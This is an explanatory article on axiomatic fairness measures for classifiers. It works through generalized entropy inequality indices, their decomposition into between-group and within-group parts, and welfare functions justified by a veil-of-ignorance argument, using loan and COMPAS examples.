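# Axiomatic measures of algorithmic fairness and the use of cardinal welfare functions for classifiers

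## Background: from tests of fairness to measures built on axioms

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies how automated predictions treat different people and groups. Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "lend" and "do not lend". Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics for classifiers, usually starting from an intuition about what equal treatment looks like. In an axiomatic approach, researchers instead state conditions, called axioms, that any acceptable measure ought to meet, and then prove which formulas meet them. Most of the axioms come from welfare economists, who wrote them to rank distributions of income or wellbeing. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to apply them to classifiers.

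### Predictions, errors and losses

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on loan applications. Each applicant has a true label y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The classifier predicts this label from the application, and the bank lends if the predicted label ŷ is 1. An applicant who would repay is a true positive if the bank lends and a false negative if it refuses. An applicant who would default is a true negative if the bank refuses and a false positive if it lends. "Positive" here means the outcome that applicants want, but in criminal justice research it often means one that defendants don't want, a prediction that they will reoffend.

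A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. The simplest one assigns 1 to a mistake and 0 to a correct prediction. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) works with the risk of each group, meaning the expected loss of its members. Under the simplest loss, a group's risk is its error rate. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everybody, so a small group can do badly without raising the average much.

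### Criteria that demand equal rates

A group parity criterion requires some rate to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates, so a bank must lend to the same share of applicants in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups repay at different rates, a perfect classifier fails the test. They propose equalized odds instead, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

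Predictive parity conditions on the decision rather than the true label. It requires that the same share of the bank's accepted applicants repay in each group. Calibration within groups extends this to scores, so in every group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should repay.

These criteria conflict. Let π be a group's base rate (the share of its members whose true label is 1), PPV the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that in every group FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). If two groups both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, but base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, their false positive rates must be 0.20 and 0.13, however the bank trained its classifier. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants'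 risk of reoffending. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so wherever the tool satisfied predictive parity, its error rates had to differ. The exceptions are equal base rates and, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes, a classifier that makes no false positives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people with label 1, and equal average scores across groups for people with label 0 can all hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even satisfying all three approximately requires being close to one of those two cases.

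### Why a pass or a fail is not enough

A designer will therefore often have to choose among classifiers that each fail at least one test of fairness. Speicher and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, C1 and C2, and ten loan applicants divided into groups of two, four and four.

| Rate in groups 1, 2 and 3 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.75 |
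| False positive rate | 0, 0.67, 0 | 1, 0.33, 1 |
| False negative rate | 0, 1, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0.33 |
| Group risk (error rate) | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 0.50, 0.50 |

C1 satisfies demographic parity and C2 does not, but both fail equalized odds. C1 makes no mistakes in group 1, where C2 misclassifies everyone, but C1 does worse than C2 in group 2. A test that returns only "fair" or "unfair" cannot determine which classifier is more unfair in its errors.

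A classifier can also pass a fairness test trivially. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires that similar people face similar chances of each outcome, so a classifier that treats everybody identically always passes. A bank that refuses every applicant satisfies equalized odds. The papers that proposed these conditions deal with this by minimising loss subject to the fairness condition, so fairness plays no part in choosing among the classifiers that pass.

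Reporting the size of the gap between groups, instead of a verdict, already means choosing a measure, and that choice needs a defense. Suppose, following an example in Speicher and colleagues, that 100 applicants would default, 70 of them in group A and 30 in group B. With false positive rates of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, the bank wrongly accepts 74 people. If the rates were swapped, it would wrongly accept 66. The gap is 0.2 in both cases. Group size may or may not be relevant to fairness, but using the simple gap assumes, without argument, that it isn't.

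### The axiomatic method

Economists have a procedure for making such choices explicit, and it has three steps.

1. Choose what to aggregate. This might be each person's benefit from a prediction, or each group's risk.
2. State the axioms that any acceptable way of aggregating must satisfy.
3. Prove which functions satisfy all of them. Economists call such a theorem a characterization.

Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, adds that the axioms in a characterization should be independent, meaning that none follows from the others. The usual way to check this is to give, for each axiom, a function that violates it but satisfies all the others.

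For example, part of such a proof might assume that multiplying everyone's value by some number multiplies the aggregate by the same number, and that the aggregate is 1 when everyone has 1. It follows that the aggregate is 5 when everyone has 5. Cousins adopts both conditions as axioms, and this consequence makes it meaningful to compare one group's risk with the aggregate for the whole population.

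The conclusion of a characterization is always conditional on its axioms. If you accept them, you must use one of the functions on its list. This is useful in an argument, because someone who dislikes every function on the list has to reject at least one axiom and can be asked which. But the theorem does not show that the axioms are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* says that results of this kind clarify ethical values but "do not imply by themselves that these values must be endorsed". The proof also does not justify the numbers used as inputs at step 1, and it often leaves a whole family of functions with a free parameter that somebody still has to set.

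For classifiers, step 1 usually produces a benefit vector, which lists the benefit that each affected person or group gets from the classifier. Each entry comes from a benefit function, such as b = ŷ − y + 1 in Speicher and colleagues, which gives 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for a loan to someone who would not repay and 0 for refusing someone who would. The benefit vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0) for C1 and (0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1) for C2. Both have a mean of 1, but the benefits under C2 are more spread out. Generalized entropy, the inequality index that Speicher and colleagues favour, is 0.2 for C1 and 0.3 for C2, so C2 is less fair by this benefit function and index.

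### The shared axioms

Symmetry, or anonymity, requires a measure to depend only on the values and not on whose they are, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) must get the same score. The condition that Dwork and colleagues propose violates symmetry because it depends on which particular people resemble each other.

Monotonicity requires a welfare function to rise when someone gains and nobody loses. For three people, utilities of (1, 2, 4) must therefore rank above (1, 2, 3). Inequality indices generally violate this axiom because the gain to the best-off person increases inequality.

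The transfer principle is named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It applies when benefit moves from a better-off to a worse-off party without reversing their order, as in the step from (1, 2, 6) to (2, 2, 5). In the strict version the result must count as fairer, and in the weak version it must not count as less fair. The sum is 9 before and after this transfer, so it satisfies the weak version but fails the strict one. The gap between the best-off and the worst-off also fails the strict version, but showing this takes four numbers. Moving one unit turns (1, 4, 6, 9) into (1, 5, 5, 9), and the gap stays at 8. *GF-Score* (2026), a paper on how evenly a classifier's robustness is spread over the classes it predicts, criticises earlier studies for relying on ad hoc measures of this type, such as the gap between the best and the worst class accuracy.

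Scale invariance is a stronger requirement for inequality indices than for welfare functions. An inequality index is scale invariant if its value stays the same when all benefits grow in proportion, so that (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) are equally unequal. A welfare function only has to preserve its rankings. If it ranks (2, 2, 2) above (1, 2, 4), it must also rank (20, 20, 20) above (10, 20, 40), even though both scores may rise. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) call this requirement on rankings "independence of common scale" in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*.

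Independence of unconcerned agents is the most contentious of the five axioms. In a choice between (2, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 2), the person listed first gets 2 either way and so has nothing at stake. The axiom requires the ranking to stay the same if that person gets 50 either way, which makes the choice one between (50, 1, 4) and (50, 2, 2). The coefficient of variation, an inequality index equal to the standard deviation divided by the mean, violates this. It is 0 for (2, 2, 2) and 0.53 for (2, 1, 4), so it ranks the equal vector as fairer. With 50 in first place the ranking reverses, because the index is 1.26 for (50, 2, 2) and 1.22 for (50, 1, 4). The axiom can be defended on the ground that people with nothing at stake need no say in a decision. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if egalitarians care about people's relative positions, no welfare function built as a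 sum of separate terms, one per person, can represent their view. Economists have usually treated this kind of separability as a mathematical convenience, but it is also a substantive ethical assumption.

Different lists of axioms lead to different formulas. Heidari and colleagues accept symmetry, monotonicity, independence of unconcerned agents and independence of common scale. By the Debreu-Gorman theorem, these axioms and continuity leave a one-parameter family of sums. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from efficiency, impartiality and equity, which correspond roughly to monotonicity, symmetry and the transfer principle. It then adopts the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts the values and gives the lowest ones the most weight. This function violates independence of unconcerned agents because a person's weight depends on how their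 value ranks among everyone's.

### What the numbers have to mean

Adding up people's utilities makes sense only if the numbers carry enough information. Utilities are ordinal if only their order is meaningful, and cardinal if the relative sizes of differences are meaningful too, as with temperatures in Celsius. Neither property alone allows comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (is Ana better off than Ben?) from comparisons of units (does Ana gain more than Ben loses?). Ranking options by their worst-off person requires comparable levels, and ranking them by the sum requires comparable units. If utilities can't be compared between people at all, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies even when they are cardinal, so no rule for ranking more than two options satisfies a short list of modest conditions.

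Many of the welfare functions for classifiers require still more, a common ratio scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose a designer scores options by adding the square roots of the utilities. Then (0, 9) scores 3 and (4, 4) scores 4, so the equal option ranks higher. If 16 is added to every utility, (16, 25) scores 9 and (20, 20) scores about 8.94, so the unequal option ranks higher. Adding the same amount to every utility makes no difference on a cardinal scale, so the name "cardinal welfare" understates what these functions require. The "+ 1" in the benefit function above, which keeps benefits from going negative, is also a choice of zero.

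### Notation and the four families

Square-root sums are closely related to the power mean. A power mean with exponent p raises each value to the power p, takes the weighted average, and then takes the p-th root. For 1, 4 and 9 with equal weights, p = 1 gives the ordinary mean of 4.67, while p = 1/2 gives 4, which is closer to the lowest value. From here on, p denotes this exponent for both welfare and malfare, although Chouldechova uses p for the base rate. The meaning of alpha also varies between papers. It is the entropy parameter in Speicher and colleagues, the risk-aversion exponent in Heidari and colleagues, an arbitrary scalar in Cousins's axioms, and the level at which a tail average begins in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026).

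Researchers have proposed four families of measures along these lines. Speicher and colleagues use inequality indices, which are zero when everyone has the same benefit and rise as benefits become more unequal. Heidari and colleagues use welfare functions, which combine many people's utilities into one number for the designer to raise. Cousins uses malfare functions, which combine the groups' losses into one number for the designer to lower. *Fairness Risk Measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) applies risk measures from mathematical finance to the groups' expected losses in order to keep those losses commensurate.

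## Unfairness as inequality of benefits

Economists measure income inequality with an index that turns a list of incomes into a number. Speicher and colleagues propose doing the same with the benefits that people get from a classifier. On this view, a classifier is unfair to the extent that it benefits people unequally, so the index can be used to judge which of two classifiers is less fair even when both fail every fairness test.

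One advantage of the proposal is that it incorporates the group parity criteria. If every accepted applicant gets a benefit of 1 and every refused applicant gets 0, a group's mean benefit is its acceptance rate, and demographic parity holds exactly when the group means are equal. If we instead count only the applicants who would default, and give 1 to those the bank refuses and 0 to those it accepts, equal means correspond to equal false positive rates. Speicher and colleagues define benefits in similar ways for equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. In each case, the criterion corresponds to zero inequality between groups, and the index also measures how far a classifier is from meeting it.

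The index can also be computed from true labels and predictions alone. Methods for training fair classifiers often minimise a proxy for unfairness that is easy to compute for one type of model, which makes it hard to compare results across model types.

Finally, the benefit function of Speicher and colleagues, b = ŷ − y + 1, depends on what people deserve, unlike the condition that Dwork and colleagues propose. If a classifier satisfies that condition, it still does after all its predictions are flipped, so a court can satisfy the condition while releasing exactly the defendants who will break their bail terms. Under the benefit function, those defendants get 2 and the people wrongly held in jail get 0, so the index is well above zero.

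### Five axioms and a formula

Speicher and colleagues want a measure of unfairness to satisfy five axioms.

- **Anonymity.** This is symmetry under another name.
- **Population invariance.** Copying the whole population any number of times makes no difference, so (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2) are equally unfair. Without this axiom, test sets of different sizes would not be comparable.
- **The transfer principle**, in its strict version.
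- **Zero-normalization.** The index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit.
- **Subgroup decomposability.** However you divide people into groups, the index is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. To get the between-group part, give everyone their group's mean benefit and recompute the index. The within-group part is a weighted sum of each group's own index.

Generalized entropy satisfies all five, and scale invariance as well. For n people with mean benefit μ, it is

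E(b) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

for any α other than 0 and 1. At those two values the formula would divide by zero, and its limits take over. The limit at α = 1 is the Theil index, (1/n) Σ (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ), and the limit at α = 0 is the mean logarithmic deviation, (1/n) Σ ln(μ/bᵢ). At α = 2, the value that Speicher and colleagues use in their experiments, the index is half the squared coefficient of variation.

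It is easy to check that the formula decomposes. For someone in a group g with mean μ_g, the ratio bᵢ/μ equals (bᵢ/μ_g) × (μ_g/μ). Substituting this and adding up group by group gives

E(b) = Σ (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α E(b_g) + 1/(α(α − 1)) × Σ (n_g/n)[(μ_g/μ)^α − 1]

where n_g is the size of group g and b_g lists its members' benefits. The first sum is the within-group part and the second is the between-group part.

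### What Shorrocks proved

Economists have many inequality indices, and Speicher and colleagues justify choosing generalized entropy by citing a theorem of the economist Anthony Shorrocks. In their summary, generalized entropy is the only differentiable family of indices with population invariance and scale invariance. That is false as stated, because the square of a generalized entropy index is also differentiable and has both properties, as does the Atkinson index, which economists derive from a welfare function.

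The summary leaves out additive decomposability, which Shorrocks (1980) assumed in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*. The paper derives every index that can be split into a weighted sum of the inequality within each group and a term for differences between group means. The scale-invariant indices form a one-parameter family that includes the squared coefficient of variation and two of Henri Theil's indices. *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2023) restates the full set of axioms for classifiers, including additive decomposability.

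*A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability* (Fine, 2019) retraces the proof, which relies mainly on that axiom. However a population is divided, inequality within groups and inequality between groups must add up to the same total. Take three people with benefits (x, x, y), and put the first in a group alone. Total inequality must equal the weighted inequality of (x, y), which is the within-group part, plus the inequality of (x, (x + y)/2, (x + y)/2), which is the between-group part. Equations like this one imply that the index has the form (1/θ) Σ [f(bᵢ) − f(μ)], where f is a convex function and θ depends only on the mean and the number of people. Scale invariance then leaves three options for f: a power of b, b ln b, or −ln b. f can also include a constant or a multiple of b, but these terms cancel in the sum. The three options yield the general formula,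 the Theil index and the mean logarithmic deviation, respectively.

Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, used a weaker axiom than additive decomposability, requiring only that total inequality can be calculated from each group's size, mean and inequality. The indices that satisfy it are monotonic transformations of additively decomposable ones. As Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) state the theorem in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, adding scale invariance again gives generalized entropy, up to a transformation. An increasing transformation doesn't change which of two classifiers ranks as fairer on the same people, so a designer who only wants a ranking needs only the weaker axiom. Claims about what share of the unfairness lies between groups require the additive version, because a transformation such as squaring the index would change that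 share.

The best reason to accept some form of decomposability is consistency. If benefits become more unequal within one group and nothing changes in the others, it would be odd for overall unfairness to fall. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, makes this argument about incomes and points out that the Gini coefficient, probably the best-known inequality index, can violate this condition. The Gini is half the average income gap between two people, divided by the mean income.

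Speicher and colleagues set the Gini aside because it does not decompose, but Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, have since derived a split into within-group and between-group terms and proved that it is the only one satisfying their axioms. Given the 1984 theorem, these terms must depend on more than group sizes, means and Gini values, so the Gini still fails the consistency test. However, someone who prefers the Gini can now report a between-group term justified by axioms.

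### Ten applicants, worked through

The ten loan applicants from the previous section illustrate the split at α = 2. Their mean benefit is 1 under both classifiers.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits under C1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Index inside the group | 0 | 0.22 | 0.167 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Benefits under C2 | 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
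| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Index inside the group | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For C1, the within-group part is 0.625 × 0.22 + 0.225 × 0.167 = 0.175. The between-group part is ½ × [0.4 × (1.25² − 1) + 0.4 × (0.75² − 1)] = 0.025, and the total is 0.2. (A diagram in the paper gives wrongly refused applicants 2 and wrongly accepted ones 0, the reverse of the formula, but here the swap happens to leave the split unchanged.)

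C1's weights add up to 1.05. Groups 2 and 3 are the same size, but inequality within group 2 counts nearly three times as much as inequality within group 3 because group 2's members do better on average. In *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, Bourguignon (1979) defined the within-group part as a weighted average. Jin and colleagues note that the weights add up to 1 only at α = 0 and α = 1. This favours the Theil index over the α = 2 version, at least for anyone who wants to read the within-group part as an average.

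Under C2 all three group means are 1, so the between-group part is 0 and the whole 0.3 lies within groups. A designer who looked only at the between-group part would replace C1 with C2. That would remove the between-group unfairness of 0.025, but it would raise total unfairness by half and increase the number of mistakes from four to six.

C2 treats the groups differently, since it misclassifies everyone in group 1 and half the people in each of the others. Its between-group part is still 0, because a group's mean benefit is 1 plus the share of its members whom the bank wrongly accepts minus the share whom it wrongly refuses, and in group 1 these two shares are equal. Jin and colleagues use "equal benefit" for the case where the difference between the shares is the same in every group, and "equal prediction" for the case where each share is the same in every group. Equal prediction guarantees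 a between-group part of 0, but the converse is false, and C2 is a counterexample.

Equalized odds coincides with equal prediction when base rates are equal, but when they differ, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still have a between-group part above 0. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and both have false positive and false negative rates of 0.2. Their mean benefits are then 1 and 1.04. The index therefore generalises the group parity criteria only if you change the benefit function for each one. With the benefit function that Speicher and colleagues use for individual fairness, the between-group part matches none of the usual error-rate criteria.

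### Why group size matters

In the earlier example of 70 and 30 applicants who would default, generalized entropy depends on which group has the higher false positive rate, while the simple gap between the rates does not. Suppose the rate is 0.8 in the larger group and 0.6 in the smaller one, and each of these applicants has a benefit of 1 if the bank correctly refuses them and 0 otherwise. The group means are then 0.2 and 0.4, and the overall mean is 0.26. The variance between groups is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084, and the index is 0.0084/(2 × 0.26²), or about 0.06. If the rates are swapped, the overall mean rises to 0.34 and the index falls to about 0.04, so by this measure it is less fair to impose the worse rate on the larger group.

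But the variance is the same in both cases, so the whole difference between 0.06 and 0.04 comes from dividing by the mean, which is lower when the bank makes more mistakes overall. This is not quite the same as giving larger groups more weight, and it makes the ranking depend on what counts as the benefit. If wrongly getting a loan counts as the benefit, as an applicant might well think, the overall means are 0.74 and 0.66. The ranking then reverses, with an index of 0.008 for the original rates and 0.010 for the swapped ones.

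### Fairer between groups, less fair overall

Speicher and colleagues prove a general result about the kind of trade-off seen with C1 and C2. Among all classifiers that reach a required level of accuracy, let F be the one with the lowest total unfairness (if several tie, the one with the smallest between-group part), and let G be one with the smallest between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, G has a larger within-group part and a larger total than F.

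G has the smallest between-group part available, so if F and G have different between-group parts, G's is smaller. If G's total were no larger than F's, G would tie for the lowest total, and the tie-break would have selected G for its smaller between-group part. So G's total is larger, and since its between-group part is smaller, its within-group part must be larger.

This theorem is hard to dispute, since minimising one part of a sum doesn't usually minimise the sum, but it is limited. It makes the comparison with F, the fairest classifier available, which a bank is unlikely to be using already. The theorem doesn't establish whether a bank that starts from an ordinary accurate classifier and narrows the gap between groups would raise or lower total unfairness, so that has to be tested by experiment.

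The between-group part also depends on how finely you divide people. If you split race groups further by gender, it can only rise or stay the same. If everyone received the mean benefit of their smaller group, the total inequality would equal the between-group part for the smaller groups. Decomposing that total over the larger groups gives their between-group part plus a within-group term that can't be negative. If each person is a separate group, the within-group part is zero and the between-group part equals the total. For a fixed set of groups, the between-group share can be anything from 0 (half of each group gets 1 and the rest get 0) to 1 (one group gets 1 and everyone else gets 0). So a statement like "only 5% of the unfairness is between groups" means little unless you know what the groups are.

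### The fairest classifier can be very inaccurate

If a classifier makes no mistakes, everybody's benefit is 1 and the index is 0. The converse nearly holds. If everyone has the same benefit and it isn't 1, then either everybody deserves a loan and nobody gets one, or nobody deserves one and everybody does, and flipping the predictions removes all the errors. For real classifiers, accuracy and fairness often don't go together, though these cases can give the impression that they do.

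If 100 applicants look identical to a bank and 10 of them would repay, the most accurate policy is to refuse them all, which is right 90% of the time. Ten people then have a benefit of 0 and 90 have a benefit of 1, for an index of 0.056 at α = 2. If the bank accepts them all instead, ten people have a benefit of 1 and 90 have a benefit of 2. The index falls to 0.012, and Speicher and colleagues show that no policy of accepting some applicants at random gives a lower one. But accepting everyone is right only 10% of the time. With one good applicant in 100, the accuracies would be 99% and 1%, and the ratio between them grows without limit as good applicants become rarer.

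The problem extends beyond α = 2. Speicher and colleagues prove that any index with the transfer principle, population invariance and scale invariance can be lower for a less accurate policy. If the bank refuses everyone, 10 people have a benefit of 0 and 90 have 1. Doubling these benefits gives 10 people 0 and 90 people 2, and leaves the index unchanged by scale invariance. Moving one unit from each of nine people with 2 to nine people with 0 then lowers the index by the transfer principle. One person now has 0, 18 have 1 and 81 have 2, which is what the bank would expect from the less accurate policy of accepting each applicant at random with a probability of 90%.

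Speicher and colleagues show by example that adding a feature can also make the most accurate classifier less fair. In a similar example, suppose 900 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay, and a bank that can't tell them apart accepts everyone. The index is 0.037. The bank then learns of a feature that picks out 180 applicants, of whom only 89 would repay. The most accurate policy is now to refuse those 180, which reduces mistakes from 100 to 98 but raises the index to 0.054.

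These results are a problem for the argument from merit. Speicher and colleagues criticise the condition of Dwork and colleagues because a court that releases every defendant satisfies it. Their own index does not give that policy a perfect score, but it can give it the best score when a classifier cannot separate the deserving from the undeserving. The minimum level of accuracy they require when minimising unfairness limits this problem. It also means that a designer cannot rely on the index alone, especially since making people equally badly off is one way to lower it.

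### The Adult and COMPAS experiments

Speicher and colleagues tested this on two datasets. Adult has 44,434 people after filtering, and the task is to predict from 11 features whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For COMPAS they used 5,786 defendants and five features, with a prediction that the defendant will not reoffend as the favourable label. They trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest for accuracy alone, on ten random splits with 70% of the data for training. They then ranked people by their predicted chance of deserving the favourable label and varied the share of people the classifier denied it to, from nobody to everybody.

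For an imaginary classifier with perfect knowledge, unfairness fell to 0 at the most accurate threshold. For the three real classifiers, accuracy rose and then fell as the share of refusals increased, but unfairness rose throughout, so by this measure their fairest threshold was the one that gave everybody the favourable label.

The finding people tend to quote is that overall unfairness for logistic regression on COMPAS peaked near 0.6, while the between-group part for groups defined by gender and race never exceeded about 0.01. The peak comes from the end of the range where every defendant gets the unfavourable label. About 55% of them don't deserve it and have a benefit of 0, and the other 45% have a benefit of 1, so the formula gives 0.61 for any classifier that labels everyone this way. As normally trained, logistic regression scored 0.145, and a between-group part of 0.01 would be about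 7% of that.

The between-group share is still small. Speicher and colleagues suspected that this was because there were few groups, and the share did rise when they combined gender, race and age to form more. But a small share doesn't show that discrimination between groups is a minor problem, because every mistake about an individual adds to the index, even if mistakes fall on people at random. These classifiers were right only 65% to 67% of the time, so most of the "within-group unfairness" could be ordinary prediction error. Whether such error is unfair is a moral question, which people answer in advance when they choose the benefit function. The between-group part can also vary when the total barely does. The random forest had about the same accuracy and overall unfairness as the other two classifiers, but a much smaller between-group share for some sets of groups.

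Speicher and colleagues tested the trade-off directly in a last experiment. They took an existing training method that narrows the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants, and tightened its constraint in steps of 5%, from no constraint to the strictest possible. As the between-group part fell, unfairness among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total unfairness rose over only part of the range, as the constraint went from 80% to 60% of its original slack, and at some settings it exceeded the unconstrained classifier's. So the trade-off can occur with a real method on real data, but one method on one dataset isn't enough to show that it is common.

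### Choosing α

The theorem doesn't fix the value of α, and Speicher and colleagues don't argue for their choice of 2. Economists use α to set which incomes get the most weight, with values above 1 emphasising high ones. When benefits are 0, 1 or 2, α also determines how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative.

| α | Index if it wrongly refuses one person | Index if it wrongly accepts one person |
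|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.046 |

At α = 1, a wrongful refusal is more than three times as unfair as an undeserved loan. At α = 2 it is one and a half times as unfair, and at α = 3 it is less unfair than the loan. A designer seems to need a view about which mistake is worse to choose α.

Cowell and Flachaire (2018), in *Inequality Measurement and the Rich*, describe a problem with nearly every value of α. Inequality should rise when someone with an above-average income gets richer, but the index can fall because the mean also rises, and dividing by a larger mean can outweigh the wider spread. For example, when the fifth income in (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10) rises from 5 to 7, the Theil index falls from 0.216 to 0.214, although 5 was already above the mean.

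The same thing can happen with classifiers. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses four applicants, wrongly accepts three and decides three correctly. The mean benefit is 0.9, so the three people judged correctly have above-average benefits. If the bank now wrongly accepts one of those three as well, the index at α = 2 falls from 0.43 to 0.40. The classifier therefore counts as fairer after making an extra mistake in favour of someone whose benefit was already above average.

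Cowell and Flachaire prove that, among scale-invariant indices that satisfy the transfer principle, only the mean logarithmic deviation avoids this. But that is the index at α = 0, which is infinite if the bank wrongly refuses even one person. Jin and colleagues avoid the infinite value by using benefits of at least 1, for example 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2. However, adding a constant to every benefit can change the index, because scale invariance only covers multiplication. At α = 2, adding 1 cuts the index for C1 from 0.2 to 0.05.

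Jin and colleagues also have a statistical reason for preferring a small α. They bound how far the index for a sample can be from its value for the whole population, and for α above 1 the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with α. With benefits of 1, 2 and 3 and a sample of 10,000 people, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.05 at α = 0 and 0.36 at α = 2. The α = 2 index can't exceed 0.17 with those benefits, so the bound at α = 2 is uninformative for a sample of that size. These are only the bounds they can prove, and the error in actual samples may be much smaller.

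They also use the index as a training constraint. Their algorithm looks for the lowest error rate among classifiers whose index stays below a chosen ceiling. It simulates a repeated game in which one player sets a penalty for unfairness and the other picks the best classifier given that penalty. The output is a random mixture of the classifiers picked during the game, because mixing several can balance accuracy and fairness better than any single one.

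### Recent uses

In the last two years researchers have mostly used the index as a supplement to group criteria. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes generalized entropy and the Theil index as ways to find which algorithm is fairest from an individual's point of view. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) includes generalized entropy among its metrics because it splits into within-group and between-group parts. The paper prints α(1 − α) instead of α(α − 1) in the formula, a sign error that would make the index negative at α = 2.

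*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* offers evidence on whether the trade-off is avoidable. It makes the check that Speicher and colleagues wanted, reporting the within-group part at α = 2, averaged over 100 runs, on Adult and on ACSPublicCoverage, a dataset about public health insurance in the United States. For a method called CNACR, greater fairness between groups did not come with more unequal treatment within them.

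When benefits are 0, 1 and 2, the between-group part measures something different from the paper's other metrics, which compare true positive rates. For example, C2 has a between-group part of 0, but its true positive rates in the three groups are 0, 0 and 0.67. The paper's stated reason for leaving out the between-group part is that those metrics already measure the same thing.

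## Fairness as welfare judged from behind a veil of ignorance

An inequality index is zero whenever everyone has the same benefit, even a low one. Heidari and colleagues object to this with an example in which different models predict salaries for five people. Model A gives each person a benefit of 0.8, while model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Every inequality index ranks A as fairer, although moving to D would lower one person's benefit by 0.02 and raise everyone else's by at least 0.1. Political philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

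Suppose you had to choose between A and D knowing that you would be one of the five people, but not which one. Under A you would get 0.8 for certain. Under D you would have a four in five chance of at least 0.9, and a one in five chance of 0.78. Even a cautious person would probably choose D. Heidari and colleagues propose that the fairest model is the one that a risk-averse person would choose from behind this "veil of ignorance".

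This proposal gives a reason to care about inequality instead of assuming it is bad. People who dislike risk will choose the more equal of two models with the same mean benefit, because it gives them less chance of ending up with very little. But they won't accept a lower benefit in every position just to make the positions equal. The proposal also ranks any two models, including pairs where some people gain and others lose, and doesn't require data on who belongs to which group.

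### What Harsanyi and Rawls concluded

The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whom Heidari and colleagues cite for the thought experiment, but their formula follows an older argument by the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi. Mongin (2001) reconstructs this argument in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. An observer compares distributions of income without knowing whose income they will receive, and assumes an equal chance of receiving each one. If the observer obeys the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, the best distribution is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the mean of everyone's utilities.

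Heidari and colleagues replace incomes with benefits. They score a model by the average utility of all the people it affects, where a person with benefit b has utility b^p and p is between 0 and 1. At p = 1/2, going from a benefit of 0 to 1 adds 1 to a person's utility, and going from 1 to 2 adds about 0.41. A guaranteed benefit of 1 is therefore better than an even chance of 0 or 2.

Rawls argued instead that people behind the veil should follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, they are choosing the basic institutions of their society, can't renegotiate later, and have no basis for estimating probabilities. Rawls thought they would choose principles that first guarantee basic liberties and fair opportunities, and then arrange economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off.

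Applying maximin directly to the five people selects A, because 0.8 is more than 0.78. So Heidari and colleagues reach their preferred answer only by adopting Harsanyi's approach.

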